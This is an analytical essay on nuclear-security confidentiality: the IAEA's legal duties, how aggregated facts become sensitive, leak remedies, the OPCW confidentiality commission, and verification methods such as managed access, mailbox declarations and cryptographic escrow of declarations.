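Overly strict security can keep information from staff who need it. If they cannot get the figure for material unaccounted for in a material balance area, they may not notice that material is missing. The IAEA notes that locked cabinets and encryption can both make information harder for authorised users to reach. It recommends prioritising integrity and availability over confidentiality where a false or missing record could do more damage than a leak.

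### How harmless facts add up

Security specialists use "aggregation" to mean combining individually harmless facts into a collection that is sensitive as a whole. For example, a public map might show four buildings at a site. A planning application might describe one as offices, and job advertisements might place a laboratory and a workshop in two others. If the government has also announced that the site stores plutonium, a reader with all these documents could reasonably guess that it is in the fourth building, even though nobody has disclosed its location.

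In this example the documents become sensitive because of how they relate to each other. The IAEA says in the draft that a state may manage such documents as sensitive even though none of them would qualify alone. A large collection of documents that are already sensitive may also need stricter protection than any one of them, since a single break-in would expose them all. Unlike one plant's inventory listing, which reveals only that plant's contents, a national authority's files reveal where the whole country's material is and which store would be the most attractive target.

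Aggregation is also a risk when organisations answer requests for information. The IAEA describes a common technique of sending requests to several departments of the same organisation. Each department may give a reasonable answer without knowing what the others have released. The draft therefore recommends that one central office handle all such requests if possible.

StJohn-Green and his co-author write that the 2015 guide did not address aggregation in a structured way, and they welcome the change in the draft. They also draw attention to inference, by which an adversary works out what the collected facts leave unstated. But the draft sets no threshold at which a collection becomes sensitive, and one would be hard to write. Almost any fact about a plant could reveal something when combined with another, so aggregation can become an argument for classifying everything. It is more useful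 to ask how much a new fact would add to what is already public. A second map of the same fence adds almost nothing, but a caption identifying the plutonium store might give an adversary the last fact they need.

### How much secrecy is justified

The best argument for caution is that a government can publish a harmless figure later but cannot take back a harmful one it has already published. The IAEA observes that once information has spread widely, moving it into a more restricted class may be impossible or ineffective. Officials also cannot be sure what an adversary already knows, so they cannot be sure which disclosure would supply a missing piece. The draft recommends handling sensitive information carefully until someone has classified it.

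This justifies delaying release while somebody examines the information, but it is a weaker reason for keeping the information secret indefinitely. Secrecy does more harm the longer it lasts. The IAEA warns that excessive classification adds expense and conflicts with transparency policies, and that withholding design information from engineers who need it can create risks at the plant. Secrecy can also protect the people in charge. A regulator that keeps every inspection result confidential hides weaknesses from parliament and neighbouring countries as well as from thieves.

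The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington research and advocacy organisation, and the Nuclear Security Governance Experts Group, an international group of specialists, argue that states keep more secret than security requires. They say governments have a legitimate interest in each other's security because theft in one country could lead to an explosion in another. Since physical protection has no inspectorate, both groups want states to reassure each other through published information about how they regulate security and reviews by foreign experts, without revealing site details.

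The IAEA's own annex rates much of what they want published as not sensitive. This includes national security regulations, general policies, the existence of guard forces and contingency plans, and the fact that a security exercise has taken place. The IAEA notes that states often publicise guards and plans to reassure people and perhaps deter attackers. The draft would give little support to a government that refuses to publish even this much.

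Knowing that a country has guards at its nuclear sites gives its neighbours only limited assurance, because they can't tell whether the guards would defeat an attack. The results of an exercise might show this, but they are confidential for good reason. A foreign review team can partly solve the problem by examining the sensitive evidence and publishing only a general conclusion. Other governments must then trust the team's judgement, and the state under review has usually chosen whether to invite the team.

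Governments have accepted the principle of sharing nuclear security information more readily than they have acted on it. Hiroshima for Peace reports that states are encouraged to share information to assure others that they are carrying out nuclear security agreements, while protecting what is sensitive. But according to NTI (2025), most of the 11 collective pledges from the Nuclear Security Summits, four meetings of national leaders between 2010 and 2016, are now dormant. Apart from a pledge on insider threats, none had gained a new country in five years. Secrecy may not be the main reason, since NTI also describes falling budgets and a summit host that has said its focus on nuclear security is over.

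Some governments can invoke secrecy laws that outsiders cannot test. Others have freedom of information laws that let authorities withhold only information covered by specific exemptions. The IAEA notes that in a number of these countries, a classification mark does not automatically exempt a document from disclosure. Officials there must explain what harm publication would do.

### What published plutonium totals show

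Plutonium is a practical test because several governments have published their stocks for many years. Under guidelines the IAEA issued in 1998 as INFCIRC/549, nine countries agreed to report their civil plutonium annually: Belgium, China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. They divide unirradiated plutonium into broad groups, such as plutonium in stores at reprocessing plants, in fuel factories or at reactor sites, and round the figures to the nearest 100 kg. The public learns how much plutonium there is and roughly what stage of the fuel cycle it has reached, but not which building or vault it is in.

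The IAEA uses 8 kg of plutonium as the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a first nuclear explosive. A figure rounded to the nearest 100 kg can be off by up to 50 kg, about six times that amount. Outsiders can therefore use the rounded totals to judge the size and direction of a plutonium programme, but not to detect the loss of a bomb's worth, for which inspectors still need the gram-level accounts.

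National totals do not always hide where material is held. Britain keeps nearly all its civil plutonium at Sellafield, so its national total is close to the total for that site. Japan goes further and publishes its holdings by named facility. The annex treats quantities held in specified locations as confidential, so on a strict reading Japan discloses information that the IAEA suggests protecting. Both countries withhold the position of the material inside the site.

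Nobody has publicly linked a plutonium theft to these figures. This is weak evidence that they are safe, because such thefts are extremely rare and an investigator might not know what the thief had read. Still, it puts some burden on governments that refuse to publish even a rounded national total to show why their figure is more dangerous than those other countries have published. One possible reason is that a country keeps its entire stock in a single, poorly defended store, so the national total would reveal how much that store holds. But the poor defences would then be a more urgent problem than publication, and secrecy would also keep neighbouring countries from finding out about them.

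## The IAEA's duty of confidentiality and how it is carried out

Baldwin, in *Technical Implementation of Nuclear Nonproliferation Cooperation to Complement IAEA Safeguards*, points out that safeguards confidentiality binds the IAEA, not the state that supplies the information. If a government wants to show its declarations to a neighbour, the IAEA cannot object. Japan can therefore publish its own figures for plutonium holdings plant by plant, but the IAEA may not publish the much more detailed figures it has for the same plants.

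Baldwin, a researcher at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, gives a practical reason for the agency's duty of confidentiality. Declarations can contain trade secrets or reveal how a state protects its material, so the state might withhold information if the agency could pass it on. The drawback for other governments is that they receive the agency's conclusion about the state without the data behind it.

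### The legal texts

Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Kazem Gharib Abadi, collected the rules on confidentiality in a letter that the agency circulated as *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). He was making a case against the agency, but the four main texts he quoted are published, so anyone can check them.

| Text | Who has the duty | What the duty is |
|---|---|---|
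| IAEA Statute, Article VII.F | The Director General and staff | Not to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information that they learn through their work |
| INFCIRC/153, paragraph 5 | The agency, towards the state | To take every precaution to protect confidential information, and not to publish or pass on what it obtains through safeguards, with limited exceptions |
| Additional Protocol, Article 15 | The agency, towards the state | To maintain a "stringent regime" against disclosure |
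| Staff Regulation 1.06 | Staff, including those who have left | Not to give unpublished information to any person or government, use it for private advantage, or publish anything based on it without written approval |

The Statute covers only confidential information, so states and the agency can dispute whether a particular fact is confidential. Paragraph 5 leaves less room for dispute because it bans publication of "any information" the agency obtains in carrying out the agreement. Even if a plant's address is on the internet and the IAEA's own draft security guidance rates it as not sensitive, the agency can't release the form on which the state declared it.

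As an exception, the agency may give specific details to the Board of Governors and to staff who need them for safeguards work, but only to the extent necessary for the agency to fulfil its responsibilities. Paragraph 5 does not define "necessary". The governors hardly need a list of batches from a plant whose accounts balance, but if uranium is missing, they cannot judge the case without knowing how much, from where, and what the state says about it. Other governments are therefore likely to see more of a state's information as doubts about that state grow.

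The agency may publish summarised information on nuclear material if the Board decides to do so and the states directly concerned agree. Under the agency's older rules, INFCIRC/66, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the Board could publish summarised lists of safeguarded items without asking the state and needed consent only for additional information.

The Subsidiary Arrangements, which set out the working details of a state's safeguards agreement, can determine in advance what a summary contains. According to Iran's letter, its arrangements let the agency publish the amounts and types of nuclear material in effective kilograms, and a list of the facilities that contain it. Because effective kilograms combine mass and enrichment in one figure, a published total of 8.1 effective kilograms of enriched uranium could be 10 kg at 90 per cent enrichment or about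 200 kg at 20 per cent. The list of facilities locates the material only to the level of the site.

### What the Board endorsed in 1997

Paragraph 5 requires the agency to take precautions but does not list them. Article 15 of the Additional Protocol requires rules for handling confidential information, for the conditions of staff employment, and for responding to actual or alleged breaches.

States pressed for these rules because they were about to give the agency much more information. When the Board discussed a draft protocol in June 1996, it wanted strict confidentiality for the whole verification process as well as the information, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997). The Secretariat set out its regime in a February 1997 paper, GOV/2897. The Board "generally endorsed" it in March, but members suggested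 so many improvements that there was wide support for consulting a group of experts before the Secretariat wrote a supplement.

The supplement was not ready when the Board approved the protocol that May. A week before the vote, Director General Hans Blix acknowledged that some of the new measures were potentially sensitive and said the agency was updating its protection against disclosure (speech reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *New IAEA Safeguards Protocol*, 1997). The Board asked him to review the regime periodically and report on how it was working. The experts met in November, and the Board later adopted the supplement, GOV/2959.

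The IAEA lists the main elements of its confidentiality regime as classification, need-to-know access, and several layers of security. To open a file, a staff member therefore needs both permission to see documents of its class and a work-related reason.

Iran's letter adds that a state may ask the agency to classify a particular document as safeguards confidential, and that the agency may never declassify it without that state's consent. Gharib Abadi cites paragraph 8 of GOV/2897 and paragraph 12 of GOV/2959 for this rule. He chose passages that served his argument, but he was writing to the organisation that wrote them, and it could easily have exposed a misquotation.

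The consent rule protects a state against a future Director General or Board majority that wants to release its files. The rule has no expiry date, so even the notice of a long-finished shipment stays confidential for as long as the state wishes. A government could use the rule to hide embarrassing information as well as dangerous information, but probably not to keep evidence from the Board. This is because classification governs how the agency handles a document, and paragraph 5 separately allows the agency to tell the Board what it needs to know.

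Departing staff must confirm that they have no classified safeguards documents. According to Gharib Abadi, they also undertake not to pass on confidential information, publish it or profit from it. The agency can check for documents more easily than it can check what people remember. An inspector who has spent years visiting vaults will remember them fairly well in his next job, which may be with his own government. It therefore matters that Staff Regulation 1.06 mentions governments and continues to apply after a person leaves.

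### One inventory listing inside the agency

After the hypothetical plant described earlier takes stock of its vault, the operator gives the physical inventory listing to the national authority, which sends it to the IAEA in Vienna.

The authority will probably use the State Declarations Portal, a secure website that the IAEA launched in 2017. According to the agency, 127 states had joined it by the end of June 2025, along with the European Commission and ABACC, the joint inspectorate of Brazil and Argentina. Some declarations still arrive on paper, and staff have to enter them into the agency's systems.

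The portal also handles design information questionnaires and declarations under the Additional Protocol, which reveal much more when combined with the listing, so it is a more attractive target than a system that carried only accounts. The agency says the portal has several layers of security. The agency also uses it to send states acknowledgements and summaries of their accounting reports.

The Department of Safeguards sets and administers its own information-security rules. It keeps more highly classified information on systems not connected to the internet, and other information on a general-purpose network with defences against intruders. The agency does not say in its 2025 report where an ordinary inventory listing is stored.

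Analysts then compare the listing with earlier reports and with the inspectors' measurements. If the plant processes material in bulk and has more than roughly a bomb's worth, they routinely write an evaluation of its material balance. A state evaluation group also uses the listing, along with everything else the agency knows about the country. Committees from several departments review the group's reports, and each year separate teams re-examine the evaluations of selected states.

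All these people may have a legitimate need to know, but a member of the evaluation group can learn about every store in the country. Splitting up the files would limit what one disloyal analyst could take, but it would also make it harder to notice that a discrepancy at one plant matches an unexplained shipment at another.

Inspectors may also take samples from the plant. The agency analyses some itself and can send others to a network that includes laboratories in China, Russia and the United States. In 1997 the IAEA reported that it had internal guidelines to keep environmental samples anonymous throughout analysis. A foreign laboratory should therefore learn what is in a sample but not which plant it came from, although an unusual composition might let an expert guess the plant.

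The Board receives a Safeguards Implementation Report each year. The report for 2024 gave the agency's conclusions, the number and type of facilities under safeguards, and the effort and cost of inspections. If 5.2 kg of highly enriched uranium were missing from the plant, the Director General would probably have to give the Board a separate report with the quantity and location.

The IAEA does not release its full annual safeguards report to the public. The *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020) is marked for official use only, though a copy is on a law blog. In it, the Secretariat asked the Board to release only the Safeguards Statement and its background and summary. In June 2025, the Board authorised the same limited release for the 2024 report. The public therefore learns the agency's conclusions and some facts about how it worked, but nothing from the listing that would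 identify the vault or its contents.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2017), a Washington research institute, accepts that the agency must protect confidential information, but wants enough openness for outsiders to follow how the agency meets its verification duties and spends its money. This seems achievable without much risk to nuclear material. For example, the number of days inspectors spent in a large country would help people judge the agency's work and would be of very little use to a thief. The same figure might reveal rather more about a country with a single plant.

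### How the agency protects its files

The agency regularly reports on information security to the General Conference. In its report for the year to June 2025, the IAEA said that both criminal and targeted attempts to break into its systems had increased, and that the attackers had become more sophisticated. It had finished a major project to detect and respond to attacks on its internet-facing network, and had checked its systems for weaknesses. It also trains its staff in security and regularly tests how well the training works.

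As part of the same effort, the Department of Safeguards began replacing the system that controls entry to its premises in 2023, along with parts of its intruder alarms and video monitoring. It expected to finish in early 2026.

The agency must also be able to access its records after a fire, a power failure or an attack. It has practised restoring its systems at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, and has installed a backup for its Tokyo office at a United Nations University site. If the backups include confidential files, the agency must protect those copies too.

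All this is the agency's description of its own work. The report does not give the number of successful intrusions or the results of the staff tests, so a state cannot tell from it how well the defences perform. It is reasonable to withhold some details, since a list of weaknesses would help an attacker. But a yearly count of confirmed breaches would reveal very little, and would let states see whether the agency was keeping its promise. The agency investigates security events internally and looks for their causes, so it presumably has at least some of the information needed for such a count.

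### What can happen after a leak

If an agency employee gives the vault listing to a journalist, the Director General can discipline him, but the heaviest penalty available is dismissal. Dismissal is a serious threat to a career inspector, but it does not deter someone who has already retired, or whose government sent him to collect the information and will look after him when he goes home.

Staff Regulation 1.06 still applies to former staff, but the text Gharib Abadi quotes specifies no penalty. His letter accused former officials of breaking confidentiality and asked the agency to create a mechanism for handling such complaints. His accusations are not findings, but the request suggests that Iran knew of no procedure it considered adequate.

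A national court could in principle impose a heavier penalty if the leaker has no immunity. Under the 1959 Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the IAEA, the agency's officials have immunity from legal process for what they say, write or do in their official capacity (section 18). Selling a listing to a thief is hard to describe as an official act, so the seller might have no protection. Immunity would matter more for an inspector who revealed too much in an official briefing. The agency has a right and a duty to waive immunity that would impede justice, provided the waiver does not harm its own interests (section 21). But the agency makes that judgement itself, and it may not want its files discussed in open court.

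Prosecutors would also need custody of the suspect and a national law that made the disclosure a crime. The secrecy law of the state that owns the uranium may not apply to a foreigner who read the document in Vienna.

The state may want compensation from the agency rather than punishment for the leaker. Paragraph 17 of INFCIRC/153 provides generally that claims for damage caused by safeguards, other than damage from a nuclear accident, are to be settled under international law. A dispute over whether the agency had broken paragraph 5 could also go to the three arbitrators provided for in paragraph 22. Gharib Abadi wrote that a breach may make the agency legally responsible, and the wording of these paragraphs gives him a reasonable case.

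The state would probably struggle to win, because it would have to show that the document came from the agency, when its own officials and the plant's staff also had copies. It would then have to put a value on the damage. If the plant had to move its uranium and rebuild the vault, the state could present the bills, but if nobody had yet tried to steal anything, most of the harm would be a higher risk of future theft, which is hard to value. Nor would money make the listing secret again. This may be why none of the 13 remedies in Iran's letter is arbitration. Gharib Abadi asked instead for meetings, briefings, tighter distribution and new oversight.

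Leaks by member governments are the hardest to deal with. Paragraph 5 binds the agency, and a government that reads a Board report on another state is not a party to that state's safeguards agreement. Gharib Abadi argued that the agency's members and governing bodies share the duty, since the Board approved the agreement with Iran. This argument is stronger for the Board, which is part of the agency, than for a government acting in its own name. A government that leaks may anger other members, but neither paragraph 5 nor Article 15 sets a penalty for the leak.

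The number of readers makes confidentiality harder to protect. According to Gharib Abadi, the agency distributes Board reports through the GovAtom website, which had more than 1,000 users from all member states, including people who no longer worked at their countries' missions. Baldwin recommends that states voluntarily sharing information with a limited audience ideally choose a single recipient, because everyone then knows who forwarded a document that turns up elsewhere. He sees little practical difference between open publication and sharing with several recipients without effective control on forwarding. Marking each government's copy differently would help trace a leaked document, but not figures read out over the telephone.

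### The chemical-weapons inspectorate's commission

Iran proposed, among other things, a confidentiality commission like that of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical sites under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The OPCW has a similar problem to the IAEA because its inspectors learn things at factories that the owners want to keep from competitors and foreign governments.

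The Convention deals with leaks more explicitly than the IAEA's agreements do. Its Confidentiality Annex requires the Director-General to discipline staff who break the rules, and lets him waive their immunity in serious cases (paragraph 20). It also exempts the organisation from liability for breaches by its staff (paragraph 22), so a harmed state may have a weaker claim to compensation than under INFCIRC/153. The OPCW (2019) has published its confidentiality policy, with separate parts on classification, handling, the release of information and breaches.

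The commission considers disputes over breaches that involve both a member state and the organisation. According to the OPCW, it can also take cases that the conference of member states refers to it, and disputes between two states that choose to use it. The conference appoints the commission's 20 members for two years. They serve in a personal capacity and include diplomats, technicians and experts in international law and conflict resolution (OPCW, 2016).

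In its early recommendations, the commission advised against having the OPCW's own legal office administer it, because this could look like a conflict of interest when the organisation was a party to the dispute. It proposed the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague as its registry instead, according to the OPCW. An IAEA equivalent would need the same separation, or the agency's lawyers might have to both defend the agency and serve the body hearing the complaint.

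There is no sign that the commission has ever decided a real case. According to the OPCW (2017), its members rehearsed a dispute in 2016 and worked through a mock case in 2017, when they also elected Iran's representative as chair. They held another simulation in 2018, and the OPCW (2018) described them as ready "if called upon". The headlines on the OPCW's *Confidentiality Commission* news page are about elections, procedures and exercises. This is weak evidence, because a body that handles secrets might not announce its cases. But the commission revised its operating procedures in November 2022, so states have at least kept it functioning.

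Confidentiality may have been breached even if there have been no cases. Al-Bab's *Denying the Obvious* reports that after the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal was poisoned in England in 2018, Russia's foreign minister quoted a confidential report by a Swiss laboratory at a news conference. It adds that the OPCW's Director-General, apparently referring to this episode, told member states that public arguments with them were not in the organisation's interest.

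The same reluctance could affect a commission at the IAEA. An agency that depends on a government for visas, access and money has reasons not to bring a case against it, and a state that complains about a leak may have to confirm that the leaked document is genuine. Iran's proposal would partly avoid this problem because its commission would also monitor how the agency protects information and recommend improvements. The commission could find weaknesses in the agency's procedures without waiting for a government to complain, but monitoring the agency would not give it power over a government that leaked.

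## Checking declarations without taking the sensitive information away

Inspectors can use several methods to check a fact at a plant without the IAEA taking away a full copy of the evidence, which limits what the agency could leak. Most of these methods are in the standard safeguards texts or are established inspection practice. Cryptographic escrow is still a proposal from researchers working on nuclear disarmament.

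| Method | What the inspector sees | What the IAEA takes away | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-premises examination | The complete design document | Notes and conclusions, but no copy | Right under INFCIRC/153 |
| Managed access | The place, with agreed details hidden | Observations, readings and samples | Right under the Additional Protocol |
| Remote monitoring | Pictures or signals from equipment at the site | Whatever the equipment sends | Right under the Additional Protocol |
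| Mailbox declarations | The operator's dated entries and the items they describe | Results for the days and items checked | In use at fuel fabrication plants |
| Cryptographic escrow | Only the entries that the state opens | A short code for the whole list, and the opened entries | Proposal |

### Reading the plans on site

Under paragraph 8 of INFCIRC/153, a state can show inspectors sensitive design documents on its own premises instead of sending them to Vienna, as long as inspectors can readily examine them again.

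At the invented plant, the regulator might keep the vault drawings in a safe. Inspectors read them, walk through the building to check their accuracy, and decide where to measure and where to put seals. Those decisions go into the Subsidiary Arrangements, so the agency's files contain some information about the vault, but someone who broke into the agency's computers would not find the drawings.

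Inspectors who read the drawings on the state's premises learn as much that day as they would from a copy. But an analyst in Vienna who later wants to compare the drawings with a new satellite image has to arrange a trip. The government under inspection also keeps the only copy and could replace a page between visits. Paragraph 8 offers this option only for design information, so the state still has to send its inventory listings.

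The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants in the United States, normally sends the IAEA the information that companies submit under its safeguards rules. Since 1980, companies have been able to ask it not to send particularly sensitive information that they customarily keep confidential. The procedure is now in *§ 75.13 Communication of information to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*. When a company submits the information, it must identify the document, or the part of it, and give full reasons for the request. The NRC weighs the company's concerns, including its competitive position, against the American promise to cooperate with the IAEA, and takes into account the IAEA's own duty of confidentiality. If the NRC agrees, it chooses a place where inspectors can read the document.

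Under this rule, withholding a document from the public in the United States does not stop it from being sent to the IAEA in Vienna. A company that wants both protections must ask for both.

The NRC can also decide that the IAEA may not examine certain information at all, where the safeguards agreements allow this. Paragraph 8 is less restrictive because it still lets inspectors read a document and changes only where they do so.

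### Access with some details hidden

Managed access applies the same idea to places. Article 7 of the Additional Protocol, as reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, lets a state request limits on a visit to stop the spread of information useful for making weapons, to meet safety or physical protection requirements, or to protect commercial secrets. The limits must still let the IAEA do the work needed to give credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

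Suppose the IAEA asks to see a room beside the vault, which the state has declared as the alarm control room. The state does not want foreigners to learn where the sensors are, so the two sides agree that staff will cover the screens and wiring diagrams before inspectors enter. The inspectors then measure radiation and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium. If the results show nothing unusual, they can be fairly confident that nobody processes uranium there, without having seen the alarm layout. They would be less confident if the covers hid objects large enough to be process equipment.

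Article 7 does not define "credible assurance", so the state and the IAEA may disagree about how much the state can cover. The protocol normally requires at least 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a place on a site that inspectors are already visiting, and an argument about covers could give staff more time to remove or destroy evidence.

Inspectors had worked under negotiated limits long before the protocol. Centrifuge plants enrich uranium in halls full of connected machines, whose design is sensitive because it could help another country make bomb material. *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) describes an approach that the countries with this technology and the inspectorates agreed on in 1983, in which operators let inspectors into the halls within two hours of a request. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary*,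 this access should reveal enrichment above the declared level while protecting technical secrets. Inspectors may look around, measure radiation, take samples and check seals. In 2006 the agency was making 6 to 10 such visits a year to a plant, in addition to its scheduled inspections, which is good evidence that restricted access can work routinely.

During routine inspections under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA can enter only the "strategic points" listed in the Subsidiary Arrangements. If unusual circumstances require tighter limits, the state and the agency must promptly find another way for inspectors to do their job, and the Director General must report the arrangement to the Board (paragraph 76(d)). Other governments therefore learn that the state has restricted access, even if they do not learn what it is protecting.

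### Choosing who comes in

Inspectors remember what they have seen, even if equipment is covered or documents are locked in a safe, so states also have a say in who inspects them. Under paragraph 85 of INFCIRC/153, the Director General sends the state each proposed inspector's name, qualifications, nationality and grade. The state has 30 days to reply, and the IAEA can appoint the person only if the state accepts. Under the Additional Protocol, a state is considered to have accepted an inspector unless it rejects them within three months.

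A state can also object to an inspector it accepted earlier, without having to give a reason, and the IAEA must then propose someone else (paragraph 9). This lets the state exclude an inspector it suspects of working for a foreign intelligence service, but it also lets the state remove the inspector who knows the plant best and asks the most difficult questions. The agency would keep the information it already holds but lose some of the experience needed to interpret it. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board.

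### Cameras and seals that report to Vienna

Article 14 of the Additional Protocol requires a state to permit and protect the transmission of data from the IAEA's cameras, seals and measuring devices, including when no inspector is present. An electronic seal on the vault door could report when somebody opened it without revealing anything about the racks inside. Inspectors have to measure the uranium before sealing the vault, because the seal cannot show what is in it.

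A camera could show who went in and what came out. Its pictures might also show locks, guards and when staff move material, all of which would be useful to a thief.

A remote-monitoring connection needs both encryption, which prevents outsiders from reading the data, and a digital signature, which lets the IAEA detect whether someone has altered or replaced it. The signature matters more if the state is the suspect, because it controls the building and the cable. Encryption does not reduce what the IAEA knows, because the agency decrypts the pictures on arrival and then has to protect them like any other confidential file. Remote monitoring can therefore leave the agency with more information than a few visits would.

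Article 14 says that transmission must take account of commercial secrets and particularly sensitive design information. Unlike Article 7, it does not mention physical protection. A state worried about pictures of its vault could argue that they reveal sensitive design information, or negotiate the details in the Subsidiary Arrangements. For example, the camera might point only at the door, or it might store its pictures in a sealed box at the plant and send the IAEA only a signal that it is working. If the pictures stay at the plant, inspectors might not discover that material had been removed until their next visit.

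### Mailbox declarations

Boyer and colleagues at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States describe a "mailbox" method, in which an operator commits to a description of the plant before knowing when inspectors will come. Each day the operator records the plant's status on a tamper-resistant computer, which serves as the mailbox. The operator also agrees to hold material on site for a fixed number of days after it arrives or becomes ready to leave. Inspectors arrive on a random date, open the mailbox and compare that day's entries with the actual containers.

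The method helps against double counting, which happened at the invented plant when a container was moved overnight. Two plants can also cause it by lending each other material. Inspectors can counter this by visiting both plants at once, but according to the IAEA, random inspections at short notice can replace simultaneous ones at fuel fabrication plants. With random inspections, neither operator knows in advance when he will need the borrowed container.

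Keeping the mailbox entries in a computer at the plant helps secrecy, because inspectors see the daily record only when they visit. This advantage disappears if the computer sends each entry straight to Vienna, although the entries are still useful for catching false accounts. The state owes the IAEA its ordinary reports either way, so even with a mailbox kept on site, only the most detailed and recent information stays at the plant.

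Surprise inspections require the operator to hold material longer. For a model enrichment plant, Boyer and colleagues looked for combinations of inspection frequency and holding time that gave a 50 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium within a year. The operator had to hold each container for 32 days with 6 inspections a year, 20 days with 10, 14 days with 14, and 11 days with 18. The researchers thought 10 to 14 inspections would suit both sides. Longer holding times also leave more material on site for the guards to protect.

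They also proposed using mailboxes to detect secret production. In their example, an operator has understated his plant's capacity by 20 per cent and needs 19 days to make 75 kg of undeclared uranium-235. During that time, undeclared containers are attached to the equipment. He avoids the 14-day annual stocktaking, which leaves 351 days. The chance that at least one of *r* random inspections falls in those 19 days is

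$$1-\left(1-\frac{19}{351}\right)^r$$

With 13 inspections, this comes to about 51 per cent. Cameras would watch for attempts to remove the containers before inspectors reached them. The IAEA could leave the cameras off until it announced an inspection, to avoid filming the plant's normal work.

By 2006, some fuel fabrication plants had used mailboxes for about two decades, but this version for enrichment plants was only a proposal. The surprise is also limited because, although paragraph 84 of INFCIRC/153 permits some routine inspections without notice, the IAEA must, whenever practicable, tell the state the general periods in which it expects to inspect.

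### Lodging a sealed list

A mailbox declaration covers only one plant. In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019) proposed a way for a state to commit to a list of all its nuclear sites without immediately revealing any of them. They had North Korea in mind. The United States wanted a complete declaration, but North Korea had reason to fear that it would become a target list if talks failed. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) had explored the idea for counting warheads.

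The method uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code. Anyone can calculate the code from the text, but nobody should be able to recover the text from the code or find two texts that produce the same code. The state combines each entry with a secret random number before hashing it. Otherwise, a spy could guess an entry, hash the guess and see whether the codes matched.

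The state then hashes the codes in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one code is left:

$$h_{\text{entry}}=H(\text{random number},\ \text{entry}), \qquad h_{\text{parent}}=H(h_{\text{left}},\ h_{\text{right}})$$

The state hands over only the final code. To open one entry later, it reveals that entry's text and random number, along with the neighbouring code at each level, and keeps the other entries secret. A list of 200 entries needs eight levels, so the inspectors receive eight neighbouring codes. They repeat the calculation and check that the result matches the final code they received at the start. If the state has changed even one figure in the entry, the codes will not match.

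A state can also open a single entry in stages. In Philippe and colleagues' example, the first layer contains a site's type, coordinates and status, and the second contains the numbers of warheads and missiles and the amounts of uranium and plutonium. The state might not open the second layer until just before an inspection.

The same technique could help inspectors detect changes to documents they can examine only on the premises. If the IAEA kept a hash of the vault drawings, but not the drawings themselves, inspectors could tell on their next visit whether someone had replaced a page.

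The scheme's security depends on the hash function. As of 2019, nobody was known to have recovered a text from a hash made with the functions recommended by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Researchers have broken older functions by finding two different documents with the same hash. A state that could do this might prepare two versions of its list and choose between them later. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several hash functions, so that each side can contribute one it trusts and the result is secure if any one of them is.

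### What a random sample can catch

Sealing a list prevents the state from changing it, but does not make it true. Inspectors still have to visit some of the sites. Suppose the list has 200 entries, 10 of them are false, and the inspectors open 20 at random. The number of ways to choose 20 entries from 200 is C(200,20), and C(190,20) of these miss all the false ones. The chance of choosing at least one false entry is therefore

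$$1-\frac{C(190,20)}{C(200,20)}\approx 1-0.34=0.66$$

or about 66 per cent, while 180 entries remain sealed. If only one entry were false, the chance would be just 10 per cent.

The IAEA uses a formula to estimate how many items to check in its ordinary inspections. For *N* items, *D* of them false, and an acceptable chance *β* of missing them all, the sample size is

$$n=N\left(1-\beta^{1/D}\right)$$

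rounded up. With 200 entries and 10 false ones, inspectors would need 14 for a 50 per cent chance of detection and 42 for 90 per cent, two of the levels that the agency commonly uses. More certainty thus requires the state to reveal more.

These figures assume that inspectors always recognise a false entry when they check it. If they recognised only half of the false entries they checked, the 66 per cent figure would fall to about 40 per cent.

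The choice of entries also has to be random. Philippe and colleagues expect that North Korea might prefer to choose the order itself, perhaps starting with sites that are already known. A state that knows which 10 entries are false could then open 20 true ones, with no chance of detection. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the United Nations disarmament research institute, suggests public random number generators for a similar task, in which a state would let satellites confirm that selected missile silos are empty. The draw would have to come after the state had sealed its list; otherwise the state could make sure that the chosen entries were true.

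### The site that is not on the list

Now suppose that all 200 entries are true, but the state has a 201st site that it has not listed. There are no false entries to find, so the calculation gives

$$1-\frac{C(200,20)}{C(200,20)}=0$$

Opening all 200 entries would not help either. Inspectors would find everything as declared and might become more confident in a list that leaves out the most important site.

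Philippe and colleagues partly address this by giving every place in the country an entry. They divide the map of North Korea into a grid of 151,200 points, roughly a mile apart, and the state must seal either a site description or "nothing here" for each one. To hide a site, the state would have to seal a false "nothing here". But a random sample of 20 points would have only about a 1 in 7,500 chance of including that site, and inspectors would mostly visit fields and mountains.

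The grid is more useful when somebody already suspects a particular place. The United States could give North Korea the coordinates, and North Korea could prove whether it had declared a site there without revealing anything about other places. Inspectors could wait for the planned visit if the site was declared, but would need a special inspection if it was not. Detecting an undeclared site therefore depends on satellite images, intelligence or another outside source, and on the state letting inspectors in. Because each answer reveals some information, a government could ask about one suspicious building after another and gradually map the sites that the escrow was meant to hide. The two sides would probably have to limit the number of questions.

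A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement could not send the IAEA sealed entries in place of its current reports, because the agreement requires the actual figures. Sealed entries would also make the agency's accounting harder, because it could not read the quantities to add them up or to match one plant's shipments with another's receipts.

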